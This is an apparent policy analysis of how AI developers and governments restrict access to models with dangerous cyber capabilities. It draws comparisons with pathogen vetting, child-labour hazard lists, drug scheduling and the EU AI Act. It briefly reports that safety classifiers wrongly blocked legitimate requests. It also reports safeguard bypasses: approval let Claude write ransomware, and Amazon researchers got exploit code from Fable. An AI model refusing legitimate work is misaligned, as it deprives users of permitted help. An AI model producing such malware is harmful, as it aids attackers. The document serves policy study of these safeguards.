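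In a Google DeepMind research strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also propose restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses, and possibly restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. These restrictions would supplement other defences, including training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use and preventing theft of the weights. The researchers say removing the dangerous capability altogether would be ideal, but that no one has yet managed this and that it might damage beneficial uses too much.

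### How the US vets people who handle dangerous pathogens

Biosecurity has an older and stricter form of vetting. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which are germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Congress tightened the rules for these agents after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture now run the select agent programme jointly.

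First, the laboratory must register. It tells the government which agents it will hold, where, and for what work. It appoints a responsible official, writes plans for security and accidents, and accepts inspections.

The FBI then does a security risk assessment of each person who will have access. The person submits fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. The law bars several groups, including fugitives, people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful users of controlled drugs, and people whom a court or similar authority has committed to a mental institution. Approval lasts at most three years.

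For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before giving access and keep assessing it afterwards. Laboratories with these agents must have a procedure for staff to report worries about themselves or their colleagues.

| | Select agents | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Registration and inspection by the government | Business verification by the company, with a US government review for Anthropic's top tier |
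| Each person | FBI check of every user | Identity check of individual applicants. For Anthropic's two higher tiers, employers check their own staff |
| Character over time | Continuing suitability checks for Tier 1 | Monitoring of how people use the model |

The FBI check uses records that a private company generally can't search, and it covers everyone who handles the agent, not just the applicant. The suitability checks draw on people who see the researcher every day. A colleague might notice that someone has become paranoid or keeps asking for access to a freezer they don't need, but an AI company sees only what the user types.

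Even these checks can fail. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a respected Army laboratory researcher who had worked with anthrax for years, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. An expert panel that later studied his psychiatric records found disqualifying behaviour that officials could have discovered, but no one had followed it up. Regulators introduced the Tier 1 suitability rules in 2012, after this case. If the Justice Department was right, the attacker was a respected insider, the sort of person a search for convictions tends to miss.

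This scheme would be difficult to extend to AI users. Select-agent work involves a limited number of laboratories, which inspectors can visit. An AI company may have applicants in dozens of countries, where the FBI's records are less complete. The checks are also intrusive, and the legal bars exclude some people who would never hurt anyone. Such checks might still be reasonable for Specialized Access, where each organisation can have at most 25 users.

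### What happens when dangerous applicants are rare

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. The vetting catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

The vetting rejects 95 of the 100 malicious applicants, but also 5% of the 99,900 honest ones, or 4,995 people. The share of malicious people falls from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 19,000 users, but about 98% of the people it rejects are honest.

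The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of applicants who are malicious. Let p be this share, d the proportion of malicious applicants that the vetting detects, and e the proportion of honest applicants that it rejects by mistake. Then

honest applicants rejected per malicious applicant stopped = (1 − p)e / (pd)

With the same vetting and different base rates, the expected results are:

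| Malicious applicants in 100,000 | Malicious users who get in | Honest applicants kept out | Honest rejected per malicious stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | about 5,000 | 526 |
| 100 | 5 | 4,995 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.5 |

The number of honest people kept out hardly changes, while the benefit changes a thousandfold. With 100 malicious applicants, and ignoring the cost of vetting, the vetting is worthwhile if stopping one of them prevents more than 53 times the harm of one wrongful rejection. That seems likely for a tool that can shut down hospitals but unlikely for one that checks version numbers, which is a good reason to leave version checks outside the restricted tiers.

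A stricter gatekeeper might catch 99% of malicious applicants but reject 20% of honest ones. Only one malicious user would then get in instead of five, but the number of honest people rejected would rise to 19,980, an increase of about 3,700 for each additional malicious applicant stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on what the four extra attackers could do. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, five is far too many, and the developer needs a better safeguard than vetting.

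If every rejected applicant tried once more and the error rates stayed the same, the number of honest people kept out would fall from 4,995 to about 250, but the number of malicious users admitted would rise from five to almost ten. In practice, the results may be better than this, because a gatekeeper can refer to the first application and honest applicants can return with better evidence. But a patient attacker can also learn from a rejection and return with a more convincing company.

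A real company doesn't know any of these numbers. Malicious applicants don't identify themselves, and those who get in may never be caught. The company can learn more about its wrongful rejections, because honest applicants complain and appeal.

Mistakes in vetting also fall mostly on people whose honesty is hard to document, such as freelancers, newcomers and staff of very small firms. If every AI company asks for the same evidence, the same people will fail everywhere.

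### Wrongful blocks and waiting times

A gatekeeper can reject honest users, or a classifier can block them after approval. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. It did not give a rate for either error.

In April 2026, a classifier blocked Helton's request for Claude to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days later. It approved another user, AppSec Santa (2026), in about three hours. Both personal accounts concern the earlier, single-level programme and come from people Anthropic accepted, so they provide little information about those it turned away.

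Helton also found that approval gave access to more than Anthropic intended. After approval, Claude wrote ransomware, which Anthropic had said would remain off limits. One experiment with Opus 4.7 can't show how often this happened, but Helton reasonably concluded that the vetting wasn't very robust.

Anthropic has since reduced unnecessary blocks. It reported that the safeguards released with Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because they now allowed people to use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. These are big improvements for people without approval, but we can't tell from percentage reductions how many honest requests the classifiers still block.

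The CyScenarioBench result doesn't measure wrongful blocks either. Defense Access stopped 46 of 50 attempts, but those were multistage attacks, which that tier isn't meant to support. To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic would need to test each tier on a set of ordinary defensive tasks and count the refusals.

A two-day wait is short for someone planning a research project but very long for someone whose network is under attack, so organisations that may need emergency help would do well to apply in advance. Red Team Access takes longer, and Anthropic gives qualifying applicants Defense Access while they wait.

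A security firm that is rejected can also lose business, because approved rivals can offer customers something it can't. For this reason, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the access programmes as a new centre of power.

### The four applicants

The 15-year-old student can't get access because both companies require individual applicants to be adults, Anthropic through its general age limit. Even without that rule, the companies would have little evidence to assess, since a 15-year-old has no employer and probably no record of reporting flaws. The supervised practice machines described earlier are a better way for the student to learn.

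Even without an employer, an independent researcher may qualify for Defense Access, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, with a passport and a history of reporting flaws. Only organisations can get access for penetration testing of a live system, even if the system's owner agrees to the test. The researcher could set up a company, but the route for small firms requires two certified testers. A one-person company might still qualify if it were credited in its own name with finding a flaw and met the security requirements. It is hard to see why the same discovery should count for more once the researcher has registered a company.

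The hospital can easily prove who it is, and Defense Access fits its needs. The security controls may be harder to meet for a team with little skill, especially after the stricter rules begin in December. If the hospital can't meet them, it can hire a security firm whose managed service Anthropic has approved. The firm's specialists would use the model and give the hospital the results.

The malicious expert has a valid passport, real qualifications and a history of reporting flaws that looks honest, so they would very likely get Defense Access. A job at an approved testing firm could then give them Red Team Access. An FBI check would find nothing. Colleagues' continuing checks might reveal something, but only if the expert behaves oddly at work.

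A gatekeeper could ask the owner of each target whether they have agreed to the test, rather than try to judge the expert's character. Anthropic already makes in-house teams confirm that they get such permission, but a dishonest applicant can lie. Checking with each owner directly would stop the expert from using the model to attack a hospital that hadn't agreed to a test, but the expert could still develop an exploit on their own copy of the hospital's software and then use it without the model's help.

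## How hazardous work and hazardous uses are listed

Age limits, skills tests and vetting all depend on a list of what they apply to. A delicatessen manager has to know which machines a 17-year-old may not touch, and a developer has to decide that writing exploits is hazardous before it can reserve that use for approved customers. Someone must propose each entry, gather facts about the danger, hear from the people affected and decide whether to list it. Someone must also narrow or remove entries that turn out to be mistakes.

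### Hazardous jobs in the US

Congress left most of the list of hazardous jobs to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary may "find and declare" that an occupation is particularly hazardous for 16- and 17-year-olds or detrimental to their well-being, and a hazardous occupations order then bars them from it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Eighteen-year minimum*, the Department of Labor has made and amended these orders since 1995 under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking. The department publishes a proposal, invites public comment, and explains its final decision.

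The Department of Labor gets some of its facts from the health department. According to a 2010 notice in the Federal Register, in 1998 it paid the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research institute within the health department, to review the scientific literature and available data and judge whether the orders still dealt adequately with current workplace hazards. NIOSH delivered its *Recommendations to the U.S. Department of Labor for Changes to Hazardous Orders* in 2002. The Secretary of Labor doesn't have to follow this advice, and the Department of Labor didn't issue a major revision of the non-farm orders until 2010.

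The department adopted the 17 non-farm orders between 1939 and 1963 and has revised them since without adding an eighteenth. One still covers the manufacture of brick and tile. Some revisions fixed obvious gaps. Until 2005, the roofing order covered only roofing operations, so a 17-year-old could legally do other work on a roof, despite the same risk of falling. A revision that took effect that year extended the order to all work on or about a roof, according to the Federal Register.

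The latest attempt at revision ended in September 2025, when the department withdrew a proposal on the hours and industries open to minors. It had never published the details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Ditches Proposal to Change Child Labor Hours* (2025). In early 2026 there were still 17 orders.

### The farm rules withdrawn in 2012

Farm work has its own 11 orders, which apply only to children under 16. In September 2011 the department proposed to amend them in line with NIOSH's advice, add new ones, and tighten the exemptions for 14- and 15-year-old student-learners. The new rules would have barred children under 16 from most power-driven equipment, according to Safety+Health's *DOL withdraws proposed youth agriculture rule*. To justify them, the department cited the high death rate among young farm workers.

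Many of the more than 10,000 comments came from parents who feared they could no longer employ their own children. The proposal kept the existing exemption for children on their parents' farms. But some parents shared ownership with relatives or held the farm through a company, and commenters said the department's interpretation didn't allow for this. Agriculture teachers, 153 members of the House and 42 senators also stressed the need to train the next generation of farmers.

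In February 2012 the department said it would redraft the part about parents, which seems a sensible response to a flaw that public comment had exposed. But in April it dropped the whole proposal, including the rules for hired children that had nothing to do with family ownership. It promised an educational programme with farming organisations instead, and said it would not pursue the regulation again under President Obama (Department of Labor, 2012).

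The department withdrew the proposal because of its effect on small farms and rural traditions. Its notice in the Federal Register doesn't argue that farm work is safer than NIOSH thought, and even mentions supporters who cited data on how dangerous farms are. An elected government may reasonably weigh small farms and rural traditions against safety, but the people who would bear the risk were hired children under 16, who are badly placed to lobby for themselves. Human Rights Watch's *US Labor Department Abandons Child Farmworkers* (2012) argued that adults should do the most dangerous farm jobs, as in other industries.

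### The dispute over patient lifts

Care workers use powered lifts to move people who can't get out of bed by themselves. The 2010 revision put these lifts under Hazardous Occupations Order 7, which also covers cranes, forklifts and other hoisting equipment. The department later relaxed this rule through its enforcement policy, letting 16- and 17-year-olds use the lifts if an adult employee helped and supervised them.

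In 2018 the Department of Labor proposed removing patient lifts from the order so that teenagers could operate them alone. It argued that the lifts differed greatly in form and function from backhoes and cranes. In a news release, the department also cited 1.1 million open jobs in healthcare and social assistance. A bipartisan group of lawmakers supported the change.

Industrial hygienists, who study workplace hazards, objected that the department had presented no scientific evidence, as reported in ISHN's *DOL gives no evidence for decision to change teen worker safety rule* (2018). The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, said the change would endanger patients as well as young workers. It also obtained a survey the department had cited, which was a seven-year-old online poll with 22 respondents from vocational programmes in Massachusetts, according to ISHN's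 *DOL's nursing home teen worker rule fails to make fall reg agenda*. The proposal eventually disappeared from the department's agenda.

The department was right that a patient lift isn't much like a backhoe, so the lift fits badly under Order 7. That doesn't show that a 16-year-old can safely use one alone. The earlier compromise was better because it dealt with supervision, which probably matters more than how closely the machine resembles others. Listing only the machine is also dangerous because Order 7 doesn't stop a teenager from lifting a patient by hand, which could be worse for both of them.

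In 2012 the department dropped proposed restrictions that had decent evidence behind them, and it later dropped a proposed relaxation that had very little. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that public rulemaking favours the existing list, perhaps because the people who would lose from a change are more likely to fight it.

### Consultation under the ILO conventions

The International Labour Organisation's Convention 138 leaves each country to decide which work is too hazardous for under-18s. The national authority must first consult the organisations of employers and workers concerned, where these exist. Convention 182, a 1999 treaty on the worst forms of child labour, repeats this duty and also requires the authority to find out where the listed work takes place. The authority must also examine the list periodically, at intervals the treaty doesn't specify, and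 revise it as necessary, again after consultation.

A recommendation that accompanies Convention 182 suggests considering work at dangerous heights, dangerous machinery and the manual handling of heavy loads, among other hazards. A country that followed it would have reason to consider both the patient lift and lifting by hand.

Under the US procedure anyone can comment, so a well-organised group can send thousands of letters. The ILO procedure guarantees employers and workers a hearing however many letters they send. This suits a conflict between those two groups, but it can leave out people who belong to neither, such as the patient in the lift. An AI developer that consulted only its customers would similarly leave out most of the people whom a cyberattack would harm.

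### Splitting the science from the decision on drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. The Attorney General decides which schedule a drug belongs in and delegates the work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). But the health department does the scientific and medical evaluation, and the U.S. Code (2011) makes its findings on those matters binding on the Attorney General.

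The procedure has four main steps:

1. The Attorney General, the health secretary or any interested party can start it, the last of these by petition.
2. The Attorney General gathers data and asks the health secretary for a written evaluation and recommendation.
3. The health department considers matters such as the drug's effects, the risk to public health and how likely users are to become dependent.
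4. The Attorney General makes a rule on the record, after an opportunity for a hearing, as the U.S. Code requires.

If the health department recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General may not control it, as PolicyRisk's *Authority and Criteria for Classification of Substances* summarises. The health department can thus veto new entries, but it can't add a drug by itself. This stops law enforcement from listing a drug that the scientists don't think is dangerous. If NIOSH's findings had been binding in the same way, the Secretary of Labor would have had to accept its account of the danger, but could still have declined to restrict farm work.

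The scientific part of a listing decision is often hard to separate from the rest. A Schedule I drug must have no "currently accepted medical use", a phrase that the Act doesn't define. The DEA used a strict five-part test to decide this. When the health department reviewed marijuana in 2023, it used a looser test, based partly on whether there was credible scientific support for at least one medical use. In a 2024 opinion, the Department of Justice accepted the looser test as sufficient, but concluded that the health department's scientific findings fully bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, after which the DEA owes them significant deference.

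The same difficulty would arise for AI. A testing institute could report how often a model completes an attack, and another body could decide who may use the model. But deciding whether a model gives weapon-makers "significant" help requires both facts and a judgement about how much help is too much. If the institute's findings on this question were binding, the institute would be making some of the policy.

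Drug law also has a quick procedure for new threats. In December 2017 the Drug Enforcement Administration (2017) gave notice that it would temporarily place all fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, and it could issue the order a month later. Chemists had been able to escape the list by slightly altering a molecule, so the order covered a whole family of substances defined by their structure. Listing a family closes that loophole but also catches untested substances that may be harmless or medically useful. The "safety margin" in Fable's classifiers likewise catches some harmless requests.

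### The EU's two lists

The EU AI Act lists banned practices in Article 5 and high-risk uses in Annex III. The banned practices include using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. High-risk uses are legal, but developers and users must meet extra requirements. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists the eight high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

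Only new legislation can change Article 5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the uses in Annex III by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers in the law. Under Article 7, it can add a use only if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as uses already on the list. The Commission must consider the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data involved and the extent of the harm. To remove a use, it must show that the use is no longer high-risk and that removal wouldn't reduce overall protection. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an amendment within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

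The test for additions is relative, like the comparison with open-weight models described earlier, and it has a similar weakness. The listed uses pose different levels of risk. If a new use only has to match the least risky of them, the list could grow much longer without any entry being an obvious mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to review both lists every year but doesn't require it to reconsider the eight areas until August 2028. Bertuzzi's *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026) reports that the first annual review missed its August 2025 deadline. The Commission published the review in May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*.

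For the review, the Commission consulted national governments, received 547 responses from businesses and others, and sorted 3,791 AI incidents from a database that relies mostly on press reports. Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% needed a closer look, and two thirds of those were related to banned practices or similar ones.

The responses support the existing lists less strongly than they seem to. Only about 10% of respondents proposed new bans and about 20% proposed additions to Annex III, but the Commission counted everyone who skipped the relevant question as satisfied. Many governments also thought it was too early for changes because enforcement hadn't begun.

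Three suggestions show how the criteria work in practice:

- One government raised the question of whether self-help therapy chatbots should be high-risk. The Commission found that most of them don't match any use now in Annex III, and decided to monitor them. They don't clearly belong to any of the eight areas either, so adding them might take new legislation.
- Another suggested listing AI that helps authorities decide who gets a driving licence, a firearms licence or a permit to work with explosives. The Commission found scant evidence that this met the threshold.
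- One government suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws, such as the one on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risk.

The Commission consulted governments on the malware suggestion and the other suggestions in May and June 2025, and its incident data ended at the end of May. By the time it published the review, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Still, the proposed ban would probably not have covered Mythos, because Anthropic intends it for defence.

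### What changed in 2026

The review did find one clear gap in Article 5, which didn't cover systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, because these systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. Lawmakers were already working on this when the review came out. The European Union added two bans in amendments adopted on 8 July 2026, and the bans have applied since 2 December.

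The amendments had to deal with image generators that can make such material but have other purposes. A developer breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce the material, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A professional user breaks the ban only by using the system for the forbidden purpose. These entries therefore depend on a system's capabilities and safeguards as well as its developer's stated purpose.

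The amendments left the list of uses in Annex III unchanged but postponed the duties attached to those uses by 16 months, to December 2027. As a result, the next annual reviews will still have little evidence of how well the list works.

### When one system has thousands of uses

A meat slicer only slices, so an order that names the machine also roughly identifies the prohibited activity. Naming a general chatbot doesn't identify a use, because the same system can tutor a child, rank job applicants and look for flaws in software. Annex III addresses this by listing intended purposes, but someone still has to specify what a general chatbot is intended for.

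Annex III covers AI systems intended to determine admission to schools, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*. But a school could paste 300 applications into a chatbot whose developer may never have thought about admissions, and ask it to choose whom to admit.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose tool defines its purpose instead, which describes how people use chatbots but fits badly with the Act's definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are stricter. If a developer presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't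 enough if the advertising promotes it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

If the developer has properly excluded admissions, the responsibility can move to the school. Someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) also discusses this risk. The original developer would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but under the 2026 amendments it needn't if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The school would then have to document a model it didn't build and can't inspect. It should probably buy a product made for admissions or have people make the choice.

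This arrangement makes sense in principle, because only the school knows what it is using the chatbot for, and it has little reason to disguise its admissions process. But a list of purposes works much less well against someone who hides their purpose, such as a malicious expert who can describe an attack as an authorised test.

### Companies' own lists

AI companies also list hazardous uses in their usage policies. Some entries resemble those in Annex III. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as education, employment, migration and law enforcement. The policy wouldn't necessarily keep ChatGPT out of the EU's high-risk class, because it allowed those uses if a person reviewed the decision.

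Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses by how often they are harmful, so approval permits dual-use work but never work that is almost always malicious. This division is sensible, because vetting can help only where some of the people asking have good reasons. At OpenAI, what an approved user may do also depends on the model.

A company can revise its list in days, using its own tests and monitoring. A public comment period would have delayed Anthropic's corrections to its overcautious safeguards in 2026. But a company doesn't have to consult anyone, publish its evidence or explain why it rejected an objection. Customers can complain if the list is too strict, but the people endangered by a use it wrongly allows may never learn that it exists.

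The list that users can read also differs from the one that the company applies. A policy might say that users may look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, and a classifier then has to label each request as one or the other. Helton got ransomware from Claude, which shows that the results don't always match the policy.

### Choosing what to list

| List | Who supplies the facts | Who decides | Review or expiry |
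|---|---|---|---|
| US hazardous occupations orders | Department of Labor, with advice from NIOSH | Secretary of Labor, after public comment | No fixed date |
| National lists under Convention 182 | The national authority | The same authority, after consulting employers' and workers' organisations | Periodic review, at no set interval |
| US drug schedules | Health department, with binding findings on science and medicine | Attorney General | Temporary entries expire |
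| EU bans in Article 5 | Commission's review and lawmakers' own inquiries | Parliament and Council | Yearly review |
| EU high-risk uses in Annex III | Commission's review | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yearly review |
| Company usage policies | The company | The company | Whenever the company chooses |

The US orders in the 2008 Code of Federal Regulations mix several kinds of entry. Some name a setting, such as a plant that stores explosives. Others name an occupation, such as driving, or a tool, such as a power-driven woodworking machine. An inspector can easily check whether a teenager is using a saw, but a tool entry can cover safe uses of the tool and miss dangerous work done without it, as with the patient lifts.

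For AI, the model is the tool, exploit development is a task, and somebody else's live network is a setting. Listing only the model restricts the hospital's version check along with the attack. Listing the task is more precise but requires the developer to interpret each request. The setting often matters most, since running an exploit on an isolated practice machine hurts nobody, but the developer usually can't see whose machine the user is targeting. Anthropic's top two tiers combine task and setting. A penetration test needs the system owner's approval, and a test of a power grid needs the highest tier.

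The drafter can also use a fixed list, a general clause or both. Users can check a fixed list in advance, but it misses whatever its drafters didn't foresee. A clause about "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, like the one in the new EU bans, can cover a method of misuse that nobody had thought of in July 2026, but a developer may not know whether it has complied until a regulator or court decides. The two work well together if the clause states the danger and the list gives clear examples.

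Delays in updating lists are a more serious problem for AI than for most hazardous work. The 2010 revision of the non-farm orders came 12 years after the NIOSH review began, but brickworks didn't change much in that time. AI developers can release several new models in a year. Even the EU's yearly review used incident data that was almost a year old when the review came out.

Temporary entries could reduce this delay. A regulator could list a newly discovered hazardous use on modest evidence, as the DEA can with a new drug, and the entry would expire unless someone showed that it was still needed. Restrictions would also be less likely to survive just because removing them takes effort. But a useful restriction could lapse because the regulator was busy or under pressure, so expiry dates are better suited to uses whose danger is uncertain than to uses that will stay dangerous, such as building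 a biological weapon.

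## How the US government came to select users of AI models in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to influence which organisations could use the strongest AI models, but it published very little about how it chose those organisations. By contrast, when the Department of Labor wants to change the list of jobs closed to teenagers, it publishes a proposal and anyone can object. Official documents and company statements record some steps in the AI case, but for others we have only what unnamed people told reporters.

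| Date in 2026 | What happened | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The letter itself and Anthropic's statement |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to selected partners | Company statements |
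| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls | Anthropic's statement and the Commerce Secretary's post |
| 17 July | News breaks that the government now approves the companies' partner lists | Unnamed sources |
| 3–4 August | The administration confirms that its framework is final and briefs companies | Official confirmation, but unnamed sources for the contents |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord | Announced commitments |
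| 3 December | The White House and the six companies set dates for carrying it out | White House statement |

### A voluntary scheme with a classified threshold

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up a way of testing AI models for advanced cyber capabilities and a framework for sharing the strongest models with the government. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has three steps:

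1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. The benchmarking process is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

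The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start. The order sets no maximum for the next stage, when trusted partners have the model but the public doesn't. The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

The order gives no conditions for becoming a trusted partner. A separate part of the order tells agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The hospital among the four applicants therefore has some claim to help, but the order doesn't mention independent researchers.

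Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The clause limits what officials may build under the order but does not remove their powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if their developers declined to take part. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

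### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21pm, it received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using them, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* recounts. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg later published the letter.

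Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries.

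The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

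According to S&P Global, Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told lawmakers that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials could still have thought the remaining risk too high, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

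Access returned in two stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, which makes sense if officials trusted selected users more than Fable's classifiers.

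By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). His post doesn't show which of these changes persuaded the government.

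### Whether using a model is an export

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in the United States, US export law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that employee's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

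Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access may release the technology gradually, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay questions this argument because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the US a program's object code (the version a computer runs) as a deemed export, even though people can sometimes recover the source code from it.

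Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. If remote use counts as an export, the Commerce Department could decide which foreigners may use many American models and cloud products besides Anthropic's.

### Nationality as a ground of permission

The directive used nationality as a proxy for the risk that a model's abilities would reach a hostile government, a risk that is hard to observe directly. It covered foreigners from every country, although the military-intelligence regulation it cited concerns only a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

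Under the export rules, people are foreign unless they are citizens or lawful residents of the United States, and organisations are foreign unless they are incorporated there. The ban therefore excluded a Canadian hospital, a British engineer at Anthropic and a German researcher who reports flaws in software that Americans use, but it would not have stopped a malicious expert who was an American citizen.

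A reasonable argument for a ban this broad is that a hostile intelligence service could easily get around a ban on only Chinese and Russian users by recruiting someone or opening an account in a third country. However, it could also get around the broader ban by recruiting an American or stealing an American's account.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a million users, 600,000 of them foreign, and that 100 users are malicious, 80 of them foreign. A perfectly enforced nationality ban would stop 80 attackers, miss 20, and shut out 599,920 honest people, or about 7,500 for each attacker stopped. With the same share of malicious users, the imaginary vetting scheme in the earlier section rejected 526 honest people for each attacker stopped and would have missed five attackers in 100.

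Anthropic could not apply even this imperfect ban user by user, because the order took effect immediately and the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address can indicate users' location but not their nationality, so relying on it would misclassify both a French engineer in Chicago and an American tourist in Paris. Checking passports would take time and would still misclassify lawful permanent residents, who count as US persons under the rules but carry foreign passports.

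Business customers make the problem harder because one company's software may send requests to a model for hundreds of employees, or for customers whom the developer never sees. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, adds that companies may have to control who uses the models through internal tools and autonomous agents. Because an agent has no nationality, someone would have to trace each of its requests back to a person.

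Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but American users also lost access, including the partners who were using Mythos to find and fix flaws. The exemptions of 26 June were easier to apply because they depended mainly on the organisation. Once the government trusted an organisation, its foreign employees could use Mythos too. This approach is closer to the companies' own vetting than the earlier rule was.

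### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing an unnamed source, that the government wanted a narrower launch.

OpenAI confirmed this the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which states that, at the government's request, the company was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". This shows that the government knew who the partners were, but not that it chose them. Twenty of the partners were on Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack.

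OpenAI gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one, so the request seems to have been decisive. OpenAI said this process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including defenders.

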